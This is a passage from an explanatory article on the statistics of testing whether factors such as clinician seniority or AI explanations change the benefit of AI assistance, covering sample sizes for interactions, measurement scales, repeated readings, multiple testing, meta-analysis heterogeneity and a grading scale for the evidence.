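Gelman's factor of 16 comes from a short derivation. Suppose that N clinicians take part, half of them with AI, and that half of each group are juniors. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of σ. The average gain from AI compares two groups of N/2, so its standard error is

√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N.

The interaction compares the juniors' gain with the seniors' gain. This uses four groups of N/4, so its standard error is

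√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N.

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average gain. If the interaction is also half as large as the average gain, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as high. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of clinicians, so matching the average gain's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many clinicians.

If the standard deviation is 10 points and the average gain is 6 points (7.5 for juniors and 4.5 for seniors), a study needs about 88 clinicians for an 80% chance of detecting the average gain. It needs about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting the interaction, which is the 3-point difference between the juniors' and seniors' gains.

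A study of 88 clinicians would have only a 10% chance of detecting that 3-point interaction. Only differences above about 8 points would reach significance, so the average significant estimate would be about 10 points, more than three times the true value. When a small study reports a large difference between juniors and seniors, the real difference is therefore probably smaller.

The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. If juniors gain 12 points and seniors gain nothing, the interaction is twice the average gain, and detecting it takes no more clinicians than detecting the average gain. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives the same ratios for trials that test two treatments at once. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the sample needed to detect an interaction is 664 people for an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 for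 one of 0.15.

Two designs reduce the number of clinicians needed. In the first, each clinician reads cases both with and without AI, as in many of the diagnostic studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed. Differences in overall skill then cancel out. If the clinicians' measured gains have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 220 clinicians are enough to detect the 3-point interaction.

The second design suits factors that exist only when clinicians have the AI, such as an explanation on the screen. The explanation can't affect how accurate clinicians are without the AI, so researchers can give everyone the AI and randomize who sees the explanation. The difference in accuracy between the two groups is then the interaction. Its standard error is 2σ/√N, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 350 clinicians instead of 1,400. But because no group works without the AI, this design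 can't show whether the AI helps.

### Points, errors and odds

Whether a factor counts as a moderator can depend on how researchers express the gain. Suppose AI raises juniors' accuracy from 60% to 80% and seniors' from 90% to 95%. Seniority is a moderator if the gain is expressed in percentage points, because juniors gain 20 and seniors gain 5. It is not a moderator if the gain is expressed as the relative reduction in errors, because AI halves the error rate in both groups.

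| Measure of the gain | Juniors | Seniors | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 5 | Large |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 50% | None |
| Increase in the odds of a right answer | 2.7 times | 2.1 times | Small |

All three rows describe the same results. Scientifically Sound's *Understanding interaction (subgroup) analysis in randomised studies* (2019) explains that the interaction term in a linear regression measures how far the combined effect of two factors differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a logistic regression, which researchers often use when answers are scored as right or wrong, it measures how far the combined odds ratio differs from the product of the separate odds ratios. Two teams could therefore analyze the same readings correctly with different regressions and disagree about whether seniority changes the benefit.

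In *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025) prefer absolute differences for deciding who should get a scarce treatment, as with the limited AI licenses discussed earlier. They recommend publishing both absolute and relative measures. Researchers should also name their main scale in advance, so that they can't later choose whichever one shows an interaction.

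A reversal doesn't depend on the scale. If AI makes junior clinicians more accurate and senior clinicians less accurate, that holds whether you measure the change in percentage points, errors or odds.

### Repeated readings of the same cases

If six radiologists each read 100 scans, they produce 600 answers but show how only six people respond to the AI. An analysis that treats the answers as independent will make a difference between three juniors and three seniors look far more certain than it is.

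If radiologists' true gains vary with a standard deviation of 6 points within each rank, and a study has three readers per rank, as the aneurysm study did, then the difference in average gain between two ranks has a standard error of at least √(6²/3 + 6²/3) = 4.9 points, however many scans they read. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, a study needs at least 23 readers per rank.

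A small number of cases causes the same problem. A hospital wants to know how clinicians will do on future patients, so the cases in a study are a sample too. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the number of cases used to measure accuracy ranged from 15 to 500. The analysis weighted studies only by variation between participants, so a study with many people and 15 cases could count for more than it should.

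Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, re-analyzed experiments in which 1,621 people from outside medicine gave 65,840 answers on three tasks with or without AI advice. In the original analysis, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the result held for two tasks but not for the third, a test of logical reasoning. Adding participants would not have resolved the uncertainty, because it came from the questions.

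The remedy is a mixed-effects regression, which lets accuracy vary by clinician and by case, and the gain from AI vary by clinician. Simple formulas don't give the sample size for such a model, so researchers can simulate many datasets with an interaction of known size, run the planned analysis on each and count how often it finds the interaction. Riedl and Weidmann did this for one of their null results, so they could state how large an interaction they would probably have detected. A null result without such a figure or a confidence interval is weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter.

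### Multiple tests

Testing many factors on many outcomes makes false positives more likely. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) combined five personality traits in people with five in the AI, which gave 25 interactions for each outcome. If none of the interactions is real and the 25 tests are independent, the chance that at least one will be significant at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%.

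The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a result counts as a finding only if its p-value is below 0.002. This prevents most false findings but misses many real ones. The researchers chose the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.002, the second with 0.004, the third with 0.006 and so on. All results up to the last one that passes count as findings. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.03, one result counts as a finding under Bonferroni and three do under Benjamini-Hochberg.

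Neither method corrects for tests that researchers ran but didn't report. A team that tries defining "senior" as 3, 5 and 10 years of practice and publishes only the best result has run three tests. Publishing a protocol in advance is the best protection against this.

### Comparing one study with another

To find factors that change the benefit, meta-analyses often compare studies that have a factor with studies that don't. Studies aren't randomly assigned to have the factor, so those that have it may also differ in their tasks, participants or AI. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, warns in its handbook that such comparisons are observational even when every study is a randomized trial.

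A comparison between studies can even reverse the pattern within them.

| | Share of juniors | Juniors' gain | Seniors' gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study with a strong AI | 20% | 12 points | 8 points | 8.8 points |
| Study with a weak AI | 80% | 5 points | 1 point | 4.2 points |

Juniors gain 4 points more than seniors in both studies. But a meta-analysis based only on the last column and the share of juniors would suggest that juniors gain less.

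The latest meta-analysis shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. As in the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from only 171 effects). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI's output came with explanations (p = 0.002) and when people and AI divided the work (p = 0.005). Neither factor was significant in 2024.

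A significant result for explanations in 2026 and a non-significant one in 2024 don't establish that their effect changed, for the same reason that such results don't establish a difference between juniors and seniors. Explanations from language models may be more useful than the heatmaps and feature lists of older systems, but the experiments with explanations may also have used easier tasks or better models. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed.

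Both meta-analyses found high heterogeneity, meaning that results differed between studies by more than chance would produce. The usual measure of this is I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. For the comparison with the better partner, I² was 97.7% in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. Under Cochrane's rough guide, anything above 75% is considerable heterogeneity.

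I² depends on the precision of the studies as well as on how much the true effects vary. Suppose the true gains in a set of studies have a standard deviation of 2 points. If each study has a standard error of 0.5 points, I² is 2² / (2² + 0.5²) = 94%. If each has a standard error of 4 points, I² is 20%, although the true gains vary just as much. The range of true effects is more informative. Assuming a normal distribution, the variance reported earlier for the 2024 analysis implies that about 95% of true effects lay between −2.4 and 1.9 standard deviations. So some arrangements did far better than the better partner alone, and others did far worse.

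High heterogeneity suggests that some factors change the benefit, but it doesn't show which ones, and some of it may come from differences in study quality. Cochrane advises having at least ten studies for each factor tested and giving more weight to differences found within studies than between them, especially if several studies find the same difference.

### The 2026 audit of teaming papers

Pooling also goes wrong when studies use the same words but examine different things. In their September 2026 audit, Shi and colleagues first sorted 86 papers on human-AI teaming using information such as titles and abstracts. They classed 74 as likely direct evidence about people working with AI and 12 as borderline. After reading the full texts, they removed 36 of the 74: 16 offered only indirect evidence, 12 were background or theory, and eight didn't make clear who worked with whom. Four of the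 12 borderline papers turned out to be direct evidence.

One of their examples, a study of endoscopists who reviewed videos with AI support, is evidence about how individual doctors take advice. The earlier study of four-person intensive care teams is evidence about how colleagues coordinate. Reviewers who pooled both under "clinical teamwork" could attribute a difference in results to the AI when it came from the number of people involved.

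The exact counts depend on judgment, so another team would probably have removed a different number. Before the final decisions, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in only 9 of 16 papers, and another pair agreed in only 7 of 15.

Shi and colleagues also had two language models each classify the papers twice without the full texts. All four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers conflicted with the full-text classification. The models lacked abstracts for more than half of the 86 papers, so the task was harder than ordinary screening. The result still matters for automated reviews such as *AutoAnalysis*. Its agents read the full text before including a paper, which avoids part of the problem. However, its developers checked the agents partly by comparing them with a model from another family, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that two models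 can agree and both be wrong.

Before combining studies, a reviewer should check who could see the AI's output, who could overrule it, what expertise people had, how long they worked together and what was at stake.

### From reader studies to patients

A factor that changes the benefit of AI in a reader study may not change the benefit to patients in the same way. Suppose that AI improves juniors' accuracy by 8 points and seniors' by 3 in a reader study, but in the hospital a senior rereads every junior's scan and would have corrected three-quarters of the errors that the AI prevents. Giving the AI to juniors then improves the accuracy of the final readings by only 2 points. The hospital would help patients more by giving the AI to seniors, even though juniors gained more in the reader study.

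Strong and colleagues note that better detection may not improve outcomes if staffing, escalation or access to treatment stays the same. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions in their review, only four judged effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths.

Testing moderators directly on patient outcomes is often impractical. The Swedish screening trial randomized almost 106,000 women and still did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Detecting an interaction half the size of that effect, between two equal groups, would take more than 16 times as many women, or about 1.7 million. It is more realistic to test the moderator in a reader study, then follow a smaller number of real cases to see whether the better decisions change patients' care. In the example above, the hospital would count how many of the juniors' errors the seniors already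 correct.

### A scale for grading the evidence

The following scale adapts the criteria of Schandelmaier and colleagues and Cochrane to research on clinicians and AI.

| Grade | Evidence that the factor changes the AI's effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Replicated randomized interaction | Two independent studies randomize a confidence display among clinicians, and both find the predicted difference |
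| B | Single randomized interaction | One such study finds the predicted difference |
| C | Interaction within studies, factor not randomized | Juniors gain more than seniors on the same cases, and a test of the difference supports this |
| D | Comparison between studies, or between groups without a test of the difference | Studies with explanations report larger gains than studies without them |
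| E | Plausible but untested | Clinicians say in interviews that the factor matters |

A finding should drop a grade if the researchers tested many factors without correction, didn't predict the direction, used only a few readers or cases, or studied people who weren't clinicians. The interaction's p-value also affects the grade. Schandelmaier and colleagues consider chance an unlikely explanation only at 0.005 or lower, and a likely or unclear one between 0.01 and 0.05. A finding from a single randomized study with a p-value of 0.04 is therefore closer to a C than a B.

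The grade measures confidence that an interaction exists, so a tiny interaction can get an A and a large one a D. A hospital should record the size of the interaction beside the grade, and whether the evidence comes from written cases, reader studies or patients. Evidence that a factor makes no difference has to meet a separate standard. Its confidence interval must be narrow enough to exclude any difference that would change the hospital's decision.
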